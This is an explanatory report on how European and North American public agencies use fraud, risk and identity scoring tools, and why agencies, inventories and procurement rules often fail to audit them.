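# Public agencies and the scoring tools they could not audit: cases from Europe and North America

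## How a score enters a public decision and what auditing it requires

Public agencies in Europe and North America use scoring tools, software that turns data about a person or a case into a number, a category or a ranking. Welfare offices score claims for the risk of fraud, and police forces score victims of violence for the risk of another attack. Prisons score inmates to set their security class, and care services score people to set their hours of help. The tool may be a points formula that fits in a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past cases. When an official rather than the software formally makes the decision, the arrangement is called decision support. The official's involvement makes the agency answerable for the result. To account for the result, the agency would have to know how the tool works, how often it is wrong and for whom, but in many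 documented cases nobody at the agency did.

### One flagged claim

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. In 2024/25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion in total. A machine-learning model checks the requests before DWP pays them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, gives enough detail to follow a single request through the system.

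As the claimant fills in her claim, the benefit system passes the data to the model in real time. She may have read the department's privacy policy, which mentions fraud prevention and names artificial intelligence as one method of processing. She cannot find out from the record which details of her claim raise or lower the score, because DWP refers only to "claim characteristics" there. Some tools use more than the claimant's own answers. Rotterdam's former welfare model combined data from the benefit administration with a second database on jobseekers' return to work, according to the city's description in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments of the people concerned.

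DWP's model, trained on the outcomes of earlier advances, estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Someone must choose a cut-off before that probability can determine what happens to the request, and the barristers' magazine Counsel reports that DWP staff review requests that score above a threshold. Rotterdam instead ranked every recipient in the city and referred the top tenth for investigation. Under a ranking, a person's chance of a check depends on everyone else's score and on how many interviews the city wants to hold that year. Choosing the cut-off is therefore a decision about policy and staffing, even if it looks technical.

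A request that scores above the threshold goes into an official's queue. Unusually, DWP mixes these referrals with randomly chosen requests and does not tell the official the risk rating or that a model made the referral, so the official has no score to defer to. But the official also does not know why a request was selected for review, and so cannot explain it to the claimant.

The official then reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. DWP calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard". In Rotterdam, too, an income consultant interviewed the recipient and decided whether the benefit was lawful. The human role matters legally in the EU, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those with serious effects that software makes without real human involvement.

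Finally, the claimant receives a letter or online message with the outcome. She can appeal a refusal in the ordinary way, but DWP has no separate procedure for challenging the model's part in it. If the official approves the request, she has no refusal to appeal and has typically lost one day. Flags at other agencies have done far more harm, which a later human decision does not undo. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities suspended the benefits of parents whom their system had selected and subjected them to hostile investigations. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency delayed people's payments while it investigated them, yet the official in charge of its fraud algorithm told Lighthouse Reports (2024) that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human always makes the final decision.

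### What a flag is worth

An invented example shows what an agency would need to know about its tool's flags. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, and 300 have something wrong with them. The tool flags 500 claims, including 150 of those 300.

| Invented example | Something wrong | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,350 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

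Precision is the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong, here 150 of 500, or 30%. Those 150 are half of the 300 wrong claims. The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom the tool flags anyway, here 350 of 9,700, or about 3.6%. An agency can therefore truthfully report that its tool flags fewer than four in a hundred people with nothing wrong in their case, while a critic, counting the same 350 people, can truthfully report that seven in ten of those flagged had nothing wrong.

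Picking claims at random would turn up something wrong 3% of the time, so the invented tool does ten times better than random selection. DWP says its own model does about three times better than a random control group. That ratio alone does not give the model's precision, which also depends on how common fraud is. If 3% of requests were fraudulent, a threefold improvement would mean that 91 of every 100 flagged people had made an honest request, and if 20% were fraudulent, it would mean that 40 had.

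Validation means testing whether a score predicts what it is meant to predict for the people it is used on. This is harder in practice than it looks in the table, where every cell is filled. An agency that investigates only flagged claims can fill in only the top row.

### What an agency needs in order to test its own tool

Internal audit capacity is an agency's own ability to test a tool. It has four parts: access to the tool, data on outcomes, skilled staff, and the authority to stop the tool's use.

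*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) uses a common distinction between black-box access, which lets an auditor submit cases and study the results, and white-box access, which opens the whole model, including the weight it gives each input. With black-box access, an agency can change one detail of a test case, such as the postcode, and see whether the score changes. An agency that receives only finished scores cannot run this test or tell which facts about a person produced the flag.

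The supplier, the company or outside body that built or runs the tool, often controls how much of the information needed for an audit the agency gets. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines colleges that buy software to predict which students will drop out. Under a typical contract, the college has its own input data and the resulting scores, while the supplier decides what counts as success, which data to use and what the model optimises. Advisers see a list of flagged students and never learn which struggling students it missed. McConvey's team used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to simulate six ways such a buyer could try to reduce unfairness by adjusting the results without changing the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of the methods favoured groups that were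 already ahead. The exact results may not apply elsewhere, since they come from one college under simulated restrictions. In general, though, a buyer who can only adjust scores cannot find or fix what made them unequal.

A published description of a model cannot replace access to the model itself. Rotterdam states in its Algorithm Register entry that its model did not process age, but Lighthouse Reports lists age among the model's 315 inputs. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the two accounts may describe different versions, but confirming this would require access to those versions.

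Without data on outcomes, an agency cannot fill the bottom row of the table. In the invented example, staff who check the 500 flagged claims will learn that precision is 30%, but not that the tool missed another 150 wrong claims. The agency can find such errors by checking a random sample of unflagged claims. A sample of 1,000 from the 9,500 would contain about 16 wrong ones, enough to estimate roughly how many the tool missed. DWP's control group serves a similar purpose.

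Even then, an audit depends on how the agency records outcomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment. A wrongful refusal therefore makes the model look more accurate, and because DWP trains the model on past outcomes, the error can end up in its training data. Hiding the score from officials helps because their errors then don't simply copy the model's. Agencies can also lack data about the people being scored. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so the department could test only age out of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. It could not say whether the model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities differently. Outside auditors face a related problem when agencies remove detail from data to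 protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one healthcare coverage, and found that cutting down or anonymising individual records can sharply raise the error in even simple comparisons between groups.

Auditing a scoring tool requires skilled staff as well as access and data. Without such staff, an agency may hold every file and still have to take the supplier's word that the tool works. Britain's National Audit Office warns that public bodies short of expertise may adopt a machine-learning model without understanding how to maintain it or keep it within the rules. In the United States, Fergusson (2023), in *Outsourced & Automated*, drew on 621 state and local AI contracts and interviews with government employees and legal advocates, and concluded that state agencies struggle to attract people with AI expertise and so rely blindly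 on their suppliers. Fergusson works for a campaigning organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and the word "blindly" reflects that, but the National Audit Office's warning is similar.

Testing can reveal less when the testers lack authority to stop the tool, because only someone who can switch it off, at least for some cases, can find out how the office would do without it. Rotterdam had this authority. The city put its model on hold in 2021 and looked into building a better one, but gave up the project after finding that it could not rule out bias through information related to origin, such as language skills. Staff who lack such authority can report a fault, but the tool may keep producing flags, and without a group of cases handled without the tool to compare against, they cannot measure how much harm the fault does.

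### Why nobody can say how a tool works

At least three different things can make a scoring tool a "black box," and they require different remedies.

Secrecy is one obstacle to auditing. A supplier may refuse to show the agency its model, or an agency may refuse to show the public. DWP withholds the model's architecture, development data and scale of use from its transparency record, citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the exemption for law enforcement. It presumably fears that fraudsters would learn to avoid the model, which is a reasonable concern. Because DWP built the tool without a third party, its own analysts can still examine it, but claimants and researchers cannot. When a supplier withholds a model, the agency cannot examine it either.

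Complexity is another obstacle, though it gets more blame than it deserves. A reader with full access to Rotterdam's model would still have faced 315 inputs and the rules the software had derived from them, and the National Audit Office notes that much of the progress in machine learning has come from models whose rules are hard to understand or interrogate. Complexity stops people from reading a model, but they can still test it by checking whether flagged claims turn out to be wrong more often than randomly chosen ones.

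The remaining source of opacity is neglect, where an organisation uses a simple formula that it never documented or never tested. The Dutch *fraudescorekaart*, or fraud scorecard, was a spreadsheet with a script attached. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, the national employment agency made it available more than twenty years ago, and over a hundred municipalities used it to score hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. The score took into account whether a person worked as a taxi driver, their education, and whether they lived in a "risk neighbourhood", a label based on somebody's impression. A high score could lead to unannounced home visits. No outside party ever validated the calculation, and Lighthouse found no scientific evidence for the weights.

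None of this involves advanced AI. Anyone could reproduce such a score with a pocket calculator, but finding out whether taxi drivers are in fact more likely to have something wrong with their benefits requires comparing scores with results. The Dutch student finance agency DUO had an even simpler tool. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to help select students for grant checks. The rule contributed to indirect discrimination. When the government apologised, the education minister called it "worrying" that so long had passed without an evaluation, Erasmus Magazine reported.

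DWP's machine-learning model is much better tested than these two tools, although it is by far the hardest of the three to understand. An agency that audits only what it labels "AI" would examine the model but overlook the spreadsheet.

### Who can look from outside, and which cases come to light

When an agency cannot or will not test its own tool, the task falls to oversight bodies, meaning any outside authorities able to examine an agency. An audit office, such as a court of audit or an auditor general, examines how government spends money and carries out its work. A data protection authority enforces the rules on personal data. An inspectorate checks a particular service, such as prisons or policing, against the standards set for it. An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who believe an agency has treated them badly. A court rules on whether the agency acted lawfully once somebody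 brings a case.

Several of these depend on someone suspecting that a tool exists, which can take outsiders years. Britain's Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels from 2015, with nationality as one factor. *When is a decision automated*, a study of automated decisions and fundamental rights, notes that the practice remained unknown until two campaigning organisations challenged it in 2020. Some Dutch municipalities kept using the fraud scorecard's formula inside another program after the scorecard was withdrawn nationally in 2020. They stopped only after critical press reports, according to the IT news site Computable, and the data protection authority demanded an explanation even later. *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, a decision by Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), records that IMY opened an inquiry in June 2025 into how the Social Insurance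 Agency selected parents for benefit checks. Journalists had published on the agency's fraud algorithm about seven months earlier. The agency dropped its risk profile before the inspection ended and told Computer Weekly that it had no plans to bring it back, and IMY closed the case.

The known cases are a skewed sample. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies had already put 31 of them into use. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cancellations, government review or legal action in 18, and sometimes both did. The researchers found their cases partly by searching press reports and asking campaigners, which favours systems that made the news, and they caution that nobody can identify patterns with certainty without public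 registers. Journalists have little to write about when a tool works well, and they may also hear nothing about a tool that fails people who never learn that they were scored. Documented cases can show how a tool fails and what made the failure hard to see, but the share of all tools that fail could be much higher or lower than these cases suggest.

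## Listing the scoring tools an agency uses

An agency has to find its scoring tools before it can test them. In a large organisation this takes work, because one office may have bought a score as part of a case-management package while another built its own in a spreadsheet. Publishing a list also lets oversight bodies learn about a tool without waiting for a journalist or campaigner to discover it. The Netherlands, California and New York now publish inventories, but all of them depend on agencies declaring their own tools, and agencies have left out some of the best-known ones.

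### What an entry should contain

A useful entry gives the tool's purpose, its supplier, the data it uses, who acts on the output, and the date and result of its last test. New York City's entry for its child-protection model has most of this. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports of child abuse, built the model itself and has used it since 2018. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model runs on the tenth day of an investigation. For each child in the case, it estimates how likely investigators are to substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The highest score among the children becomes the score for the case. A quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and it chooses those with the highest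 scores. Its reviewers look for gaps in documentation and practice and raise them with the field office. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

A reader can learn a good deal from this, but not whether the model works. ACS reports that it tested the latest version on 205,241 past observations, but not how often the predictions were right. The city's form had no field for that. The appendix to an earlier list, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024), sets out nine things to report, which include neither accuracy nor the date of the last test. California's law, *Section 11546.45.5* of the California Government Code (2024), requires more evidence but not the supplier's name.

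| What an entry should give | New York City's 2023 form | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Required | Required |
| Supplier | Required, with the name "when feasible" | Not required |
| Data | Required | Required, by category |
| Who acts on the output | Only how the agency uses the output | Only which decision the tool supports |
| Last test and its result | Not required | Results of any research; accuracy figures optional |

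Agencies tend to fill optional fields in an inventory with descriptions rather than figures. California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, buys fraud-scoring software from Thomson Reuters. Its entry in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists false positives as one measure of the software's accuracy but gives no false positive rate. The Employment Development Department also promises a thorough analysis of bias if it detects any.

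Even an entry with little detail can contain important information. California's corrections department scores prisoners from 1 to 5 based on age, gender and criminal history, and its entry shows that a score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community reentry programmes. A prisoner who disputes an automated score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history, because the department cannot change the score.

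### How California's list came out empty

Neither of those tools was in California's first inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. A 2023 law requires the state's Department of Technology to compile the inventory every year. For the first one, the department surveyed 204 agencies. None of the 198 that replied reported any such systems, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

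Reporters at the Californian newsroom CalMatters (2025) easily identified candidates for the state's inventory. The corrections department gives the vast majority of prisoners a reoffending score, partly with a commercial tool called COMPAS that has faced accusations of racial bias. The employment department had scored claims with Thomson Reuters software in 2020 and then, over the Christmas holidays, paused payments to 1.1 million people. Some 600,000 of those claims, more than half, later proved legitimate. When CalMatters asked whether the software was still in use, the department refused to answer, saying the information could help criminals. A year later it named the software in the second inventory, along with the categories of data it uses, so it is hard to see what the refusal had protected. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms, as a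 separate bill proposed, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though the state had reported having none.

California's agencies reported using no such systems, even though the state's definition is broad. It covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and it explicitly includes scores. The technology department's *Frequently Asked Questions* even gave software that recommends approving or denying benefits as an example of a system agencies should report. The problem was that each agency applied the definition to itself, and the department referred agencies to their own lawyers for help interpreting the law. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that he knew only what the agencies reported. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, two researchers who think transparency laws of this kind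 are bound to fail, asked for the data behind the agencies' reports. Their CalMatters article, *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), describes the spreadsheet they received, which had a column for whether each agency used such a system and the word "no" for every agency.

For the second inventory, in June 2026, the technology department questioned agencies about their answers, and the list grew to six systems in use. One was COMPAS, which the prisons had been using for at least a decade, as Johnson notes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. But the department interviewed agencies that had reported a system. That can remove tools that don't belong on the list, but it is a poor way to find tools that nobody declared.

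Six agencies withdrew seven systems. Most of these decisions were straightforward, such as withdrawing a cybersecurity monitor and a camera system with its automated features switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge from outside. The department said the system consisted only of compilations of data, which the law exempts.

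One of the technology department's screening questions could also exclude real scoring tools from the list. It asked whether staff used a simple output for "immediate decision making" or a more complex one as part of a wider review. The statute makes no such distinction, and almost any agency with decision support can describe its tool as part of a wider review. Copeland and Glaberson name two tools that are still missing. One is an assessment system that, they write, has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other predicts risk among people on Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for low-income people.

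New York State's first inventory has similar gaps. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything, much as a state audit had predicted. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools for handling documents and forms but not the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. Zou also checked the list against state contracts and found that the State Police use a threat-monitoring service they had not listed. Any oversight body could repeat that check, but it finds only purchased tools and would miss the ACS model, which has no supplier and therefore no contract.

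### The reward for calling a tool low-risk

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 government organisations. The organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, 5% of which were in the public Algorithm Register. That percentage overstates the gap, because the total includes 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already ended, and about two-thirds of all the systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text. But even if every registered system was among the 125 that were neither experiments nor ended, the register covered fewer than one in five of those.

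The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems against the opportunities. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as expected, in some cases because nobody had set a goal. They nevertheless classed most of their systems as "minimal risk", though they had little basis for doing so where they had never weighed the risks. The auditors saw an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act sets extra conditions for high-risk ones. This doesn't prove that anyone misclassified a system on purpose.

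The Dutch register had grown to 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025). Cities such as Rotterdam also use the register, so this total cannot be compared with the 433 systems in the survey. The government had promised in 2023 to register at least its high-risk algorithms by 2025, as the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025) reminded parliament. Parliament then asked every ministry for a plan covering a wider group of algorithms.

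The Dutch government's guidance now sorts algorithms into three categories: A for high-risk AI as defined in the AI Act, B for other "impactful" algorithms, and C for anything an agency publishes for other reasons. Parliament also asked specifically for risk-selection algorithms, which pick people out for checks, to be included. The government accepts that these can fall under A or B in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. This partly solves the problem of definitions, because a spreadsheet like the fraud scorecard can count as impactful without anyone deciding whether it is AI.

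Agencies still classify their own algorithms. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs placed two of its registered algorithms in category A, ten in B and nine in C, and aimed to have all the algorithms it had judged impactful in the register by March 2026. The Inlichtingenbureau, which supplies municipalities with data for checking benefits, reported no high-risk systems and 16 impactful algorithms, none of them for risk selection. It had counted 25 algorithms a year earlier, and the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs attributes the drop partly to the end of a service. To check such counts, an outsider would need to see the algorithms an agency left out, but the register shows only those it decided to include. In 2025, at parliament's request, the interior ministry examined whether to make registration a legal duty. The letter published by the upper house refers only to encouraging public bodies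 to register.

### Tools that went missing in New York City

In 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of AI in New York City's government. It covered the Administration for Children's Services, the police, the Department of Education and the Department of Buildings. City agencies had declared 23 tools in 2020, but only 16 appeared in the public report, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

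Tools were left off the city's lists at different stages. The Department of Education never declared Teach to One 360, which uses AI to write personalised lesson plans. The Department of Probation declared its tools, but the city advised that they did not need to be disclosed. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it used no AI itself. It allowed approved facade inspectors to use AI but did not think it was responsible for overseeing them, so it had no record of what they used. The department still reports no tools in the city's lists for 2023 and 2025.

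The police kept no inventory. They told the auditors that they had tried the facial recognition service Clearview AI for 90 days in 2019, but VICE reports that the auditors found officers requesting and getting access for six months after the trial ended. The police relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for an evaluation of their facial recognition software's accuracy. They had not reviewed the results or decided what level of accuracy they would accept, so they had no standard for judging a result too poor. The police answered that human officers review every potential match.

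ACS came out best, and was the only agency that kept detailed records of its tools. It defended its model by comparing it with experienced caseworkers, and found that the model identified risk better, produced fewer false positives and was more equitable across racial and ethnic groups. The comparison was sensible, since people would have to choose the 3,000 cases without the model. But ACS could not produce logs of the bias tests it said it ran routinely, or say how often it ran them. Another weakness is that the model predicts caseworkers' findings. Anjana Samat, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told VICE that this assumes past findings were largely accurate. DWP's model has the same weakness because it was trained on officials' past decisions. ACS replied that it had dealt with the auditors' concerns or was doing so.

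The auditors also asked whether members of the public could complain about the model. ACS answered that "there would be no basis for a complaint", because the model only decides which cases its staff look at first. That argument has some merit, since the extra review is a check on the agency's own staff and the investigators never see the score. Samat worried that the tool could still put pressure on a caseworker to substantiate a case. The ranking also determines which cases go without a review, as about 47,000 investigations a year do. A child whose danger the model underrates loses a safeguard, and the family never hears of it. ACS's position is also hard to reconcile with its own reporting, because it lists this tool under city rules that cover only tools that help with decisions materially affecting the public's rights, safety or interests.

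A follow-up from DiNapoli's office, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, and it still had no agreed definition of AI. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city also had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

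The city pointed to the record number of tools in its latest list, which had 86 in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. A long list can still miss the tools that matter most to the people they score. Of the 46 entries for 2023, 16 came from the health department, most of them programs for processing genetic sequences, and another entry was an assistant for writing computer code. The Department of Probation reported nothing that year or in 2025. At a council hearing in October 2024, an official of the technology office that compiles the list said it could not independently verify every submission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The City Council has since passed a law requiring the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and set up a complaints process. By the time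 of the follow-up audit, the city had budgeted for six posts and announced nothing more about the office's work.

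## Getting evidence and access from the supplier

Many of the tools on these lists come from outside suppliers. An agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract. If it signs without securing evidence and access, it may have nothing to show a person who disputes a score. Houston's school district could not check the scores a supplier had calculated for its teachers, and a Dutch minister referred government auditors to a supplier.

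### What to secure before signing

An agency needs test results from a population like its own, because a model that works for one group of claimants can fail for another. The Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021), which examines a purchase of police software, comes with a list of questions for public buyers, including what data the supplier has on false positives and on false negatives, which are cases the tool should have flagged but missed. Good tests cost money because someone has to find enough people or past cases with known outcomes. A supplier may say it has already tested the product for other customers, but those results help only if the agency can see whom the tests covered.

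The supplier also chose what to test, so the agency needs the right to run its own tests and will have to pay for staff who can design them. Suppliers are likely to object that access would expose trade secrets. Black-box access, which keeps the model itself hidden, avoids most of that problem, and a confidentiality agreement can cover any access beyond that.

For each case, a log should record the input data, the model version and the score. The agency must be able to link the log to what its officials later found. Storing these records costs money and creates a privacy risk. Suppliers may want to keep performance data for themselves, because it can help them improve the product for other customers.

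A test result applies only to the version tested, so the contract should require notice of changes. The Utah office goes further and wants suppliers to answer its questions again for each new version. A company with hundreds of customers will not want to hold back an update while one agency tests it. The agency may have to settle for a short notice period, or pay to stay on the old version for a while.

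Courts and auditors may need to see the same material, and a confidentiality clause can make that difficult. Permission to disclose is easy to get if the agency negotiates it at the start. The supplier again worries about trade secrets, but a judge or an audit office can examine a document without publishing it.

The agency also needs the right to end the contract if the tool fails its tests, and to take its data and logs with it. For young companies, the Utah office suggests placing the code in escrow, so that a third party holds a copy in case the company goes out of business. It warns that large companies frequently drop products too, even under signed contracts. A supplier that can lose the contract over a failed test may charge more for the risk. The agency also has to maintain its staff's skills, because it can leave only if they still know how to do the work without the tool.

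Neither the Utah review nor Ontario's larger 2026 audit gives a cost for these terms, but the Ontario audit shows what can happen when a buyer asks for evidence and then does little with it.

### A face check tested on 214 people

Ontario bought its Document Verification Service so that residents could prove their identity online. Users take a live video, smiling or moving their face to show that they are real people, and facial recognition software checks the match. The province expects people to eventually use the service to access social assistance and health programmes, so a wrongful rejection could delay a benefit.

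Ontario's rules on AI require tools that suppliers have trained and tested on representative data. The responsible ministry had two test reports from the supplier, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The November 2022 report covered 214 people, a group the supplier described as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. A February 2023 test of whether the software could detect faked faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge these limitations. At the time of the audit, it had no plan to run more representative tests or to monitor bias after the launch.

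A sample of 214 people is too small for comparing groups. If a minority makes up 5% of the sample, the test includes about 11 of its members. If the software wrongly rejects one in ten people from this minority, there is still about a 31% chance (0.9 to the power of 11) that all 11 get through and the test shows no problem. With 100 members of the minority in the test, that chance would be less than one in 30,000.

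The ministry agreed to validate suppliers' test results in future. It also said it was introducing the service in phases, testing it on diverse users and offering in-person alternatives, but the auditors have not yet verified this. The ministry added that it grounds AI systems in approved data sources, which may help with a chatbot but has little obvious bearing on whether a face check rejects some groups more often than others.

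### How a supplier could pass with zero for accuracy

The auditors also examined how Ontario chose suppliers of "AI scribes", software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and writes the medical notes. The case is relevant here only as evidence about procurement, since the software does not produce scores. The auditors published the buyer's full marking scheme, so anyone can work out what a supplier had to prove.

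Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with health bodies. Doctors and other providers can buy from its approved list but can also buy elsewhere. In the first stage, suppliers declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then marked the bids out of 530 points. A bid needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum mark for any single criterion.

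| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved suppliers | Invented bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 159 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 | 120 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Security, including outside audit reports | 93 | 55 | 0 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Note formats, including several speakers | 47 | 43 | 47 |
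| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 407 |

The invented bidder scores zero for accuracy, security and bias and still passes by 36 points. Such a bidder probably never applied, but the average approved supplier could also have lost all 12 of its accuracy points and passed with 393. A company with no presence in Ontario could score at most 371, so it would have needed full marks for everything else to pass.

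Supply Ontario tested accuracy by giving every bidder the same two simulated consultations and having medical professionals compare the resulting notes with the recordings. The audit's summary reports errors by "most" approved suppliers, but its detailed findings show errors by all 20. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included invented information, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody on the recording had discussed any. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The evaluators had done their work properly, but the marking scheme gave accuracy less than 4% of the points.

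Even these results may overstate how well the products work. Bidders produced the notes on their own premises with nobody watching, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

Supply Ontario relied on signed statements for security too. All 20 approved suppliers declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 submitted no outside audit report or equivalent certification, and five submitted no assessment of security threats or privacy. The rules let bidders give a date for supplying the documents instead, which helps explain how so many passed without them. When a supplier did submit an audit report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether it noted exceptions, but not whether it covered the controls expected for AI. For bias, suppliers had to describe their procedures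 but did not have to submit test results.

If Supply Ontario had required an outside report or certificate by the deadline, it would have approved only nine of the 20 suppliers, unless some of the other 11 could have produced one in time. Small companies would probably have had the most trouble meeting this requirement. A security certificate would not have revealed that a product recorded the wrong drug, so the buyer would still have needed the accuracy test.

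Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future, arguing that the first-stage requirements and second-stage marks together already gave them enough. That is hard to accept because the first stage consisted of suppliers' own declarations. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum marks, which is arguably the more important change, because bidders could then no longer make up for inaccurate notes with a strong local presence. It will also require bias test results from future bidders, and it has added a requirement for annual security audit reports to all its current scribe contracts. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations.

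The remaining safeguard is the doctor, who is supposed to check the notes. OntarioMD, one of the health bodies involved, had issued guidelines on this, but the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked. Supply Ontario said it would explore with suppliers whether future products could require this confirmation.

### Claims about bias in New York's prisons

Ontario's auditors could read the suppliers' test reports, but New York State's prison service had no error figures for the software that monitors prisoners' phone calls. The software is meant to ensure that prisoners make only authorised calls, and a mistake can expose a prisoner to an unjustified investigation. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli examined the software in an April 2025 audit of four agencies, as the law blog NYPPL reported in *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series*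 (2025).

The prison service owns the recordings, and its contract bars the supplier from using or sharing them without the service's consent. But the contract contained no terms on reducing bias. The supplier told the auditors how it reduced bias, but they could not verify that its measures worked, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), a local news report. The prison service did not measure the software's error rate.

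The agency could have started checking the software without the supplier's help. It owns the recordings, so its staff could have listened to a random sample of flagged and unflagged calls and counted the software's mistakes for different groups of prisoners. A better contract would have made it easier to find out why the software made those mistakes and to get the supplier to fix them.

The Office for the Aging had a weaker contract. It gives older people a talking device meant to ease loneliness, which is not a scoring tool either. Its officials told the auditors that the supplier was responsible for the accuracy of the device's answers, but the contract did not require this and the office did not check. The office said the developers own the recorded and performance data, but its officials did not know whether the supplier could use the data to build other products.

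The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was the only one of the four agencies with a policy requiring periodic reviews of its AI, but it had not carried any out. It had also exempted the facial recognition software that is missing from the state's inventory because it did not consider the software AI. The state's definition, however, explicitly includes systems that take information from images and make recommendations based on it. The DMV generally disagreed with the audit's findings but accepted the recommendations, including one to review the software with the state's IT office.

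New York State's IT office told Government Technology that the state's first chief AI officer was already working on stronger rules and more training (*New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*). In June 2026, however, the office removed a provision that would have required some agencies to assess risks jointly with it, Zou reports. Agencies now assess risks largely on their own. Dru Rai, who heads the office, had told legislators in February, "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk." An agency without its own specialists may therefore have little expert help when it questions a supplier.

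At the fourth agency, the Department of Transportation, the auditors could not even establish whether a product they examined used AI. The supplier said the product used AI for other customers but not for the department.

### The AI that Utah did not get

Utah's Attorney General had a similar problem with Live Time, an emergency monitoring system that the office bought from Banjo in 2019. In its bid, Banjo said its software would combine social media with other sources to detect events such as child abductions, shootings and traffic accidents as they happened. The purchase later raised concerns about privacy and bias, and the Attorney General asked the State Auditor, John Dougall, to look into it.

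Dougall convened a commission, and Banjo presented the product to it in June 2020. The commission saw a dashboard that combined data from emergency call centres, police agencies and traffic cameras. The dashboard showed no sign of Twitter data, although Banjo said it had an agreement to collect it. Banjo also told the commission that it used no techniques that met the industry's definition of AI.

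Utah signed with Banjo before anyone had checked the company's claims about Live Time. Banjo had promoted the system by describing how it helped solve a simulated child abduction, and the Attorney General's office accepted the company's account. The Utah Office of the State Auditor observes that a skilled operator might have achieved the same result without any AI. The Attorney General's office could have tested this by giving several simulated cases to staff with and without Live Time. Other bidders may also have lost out, because they might have been able to supply what Banjo actually delivered.

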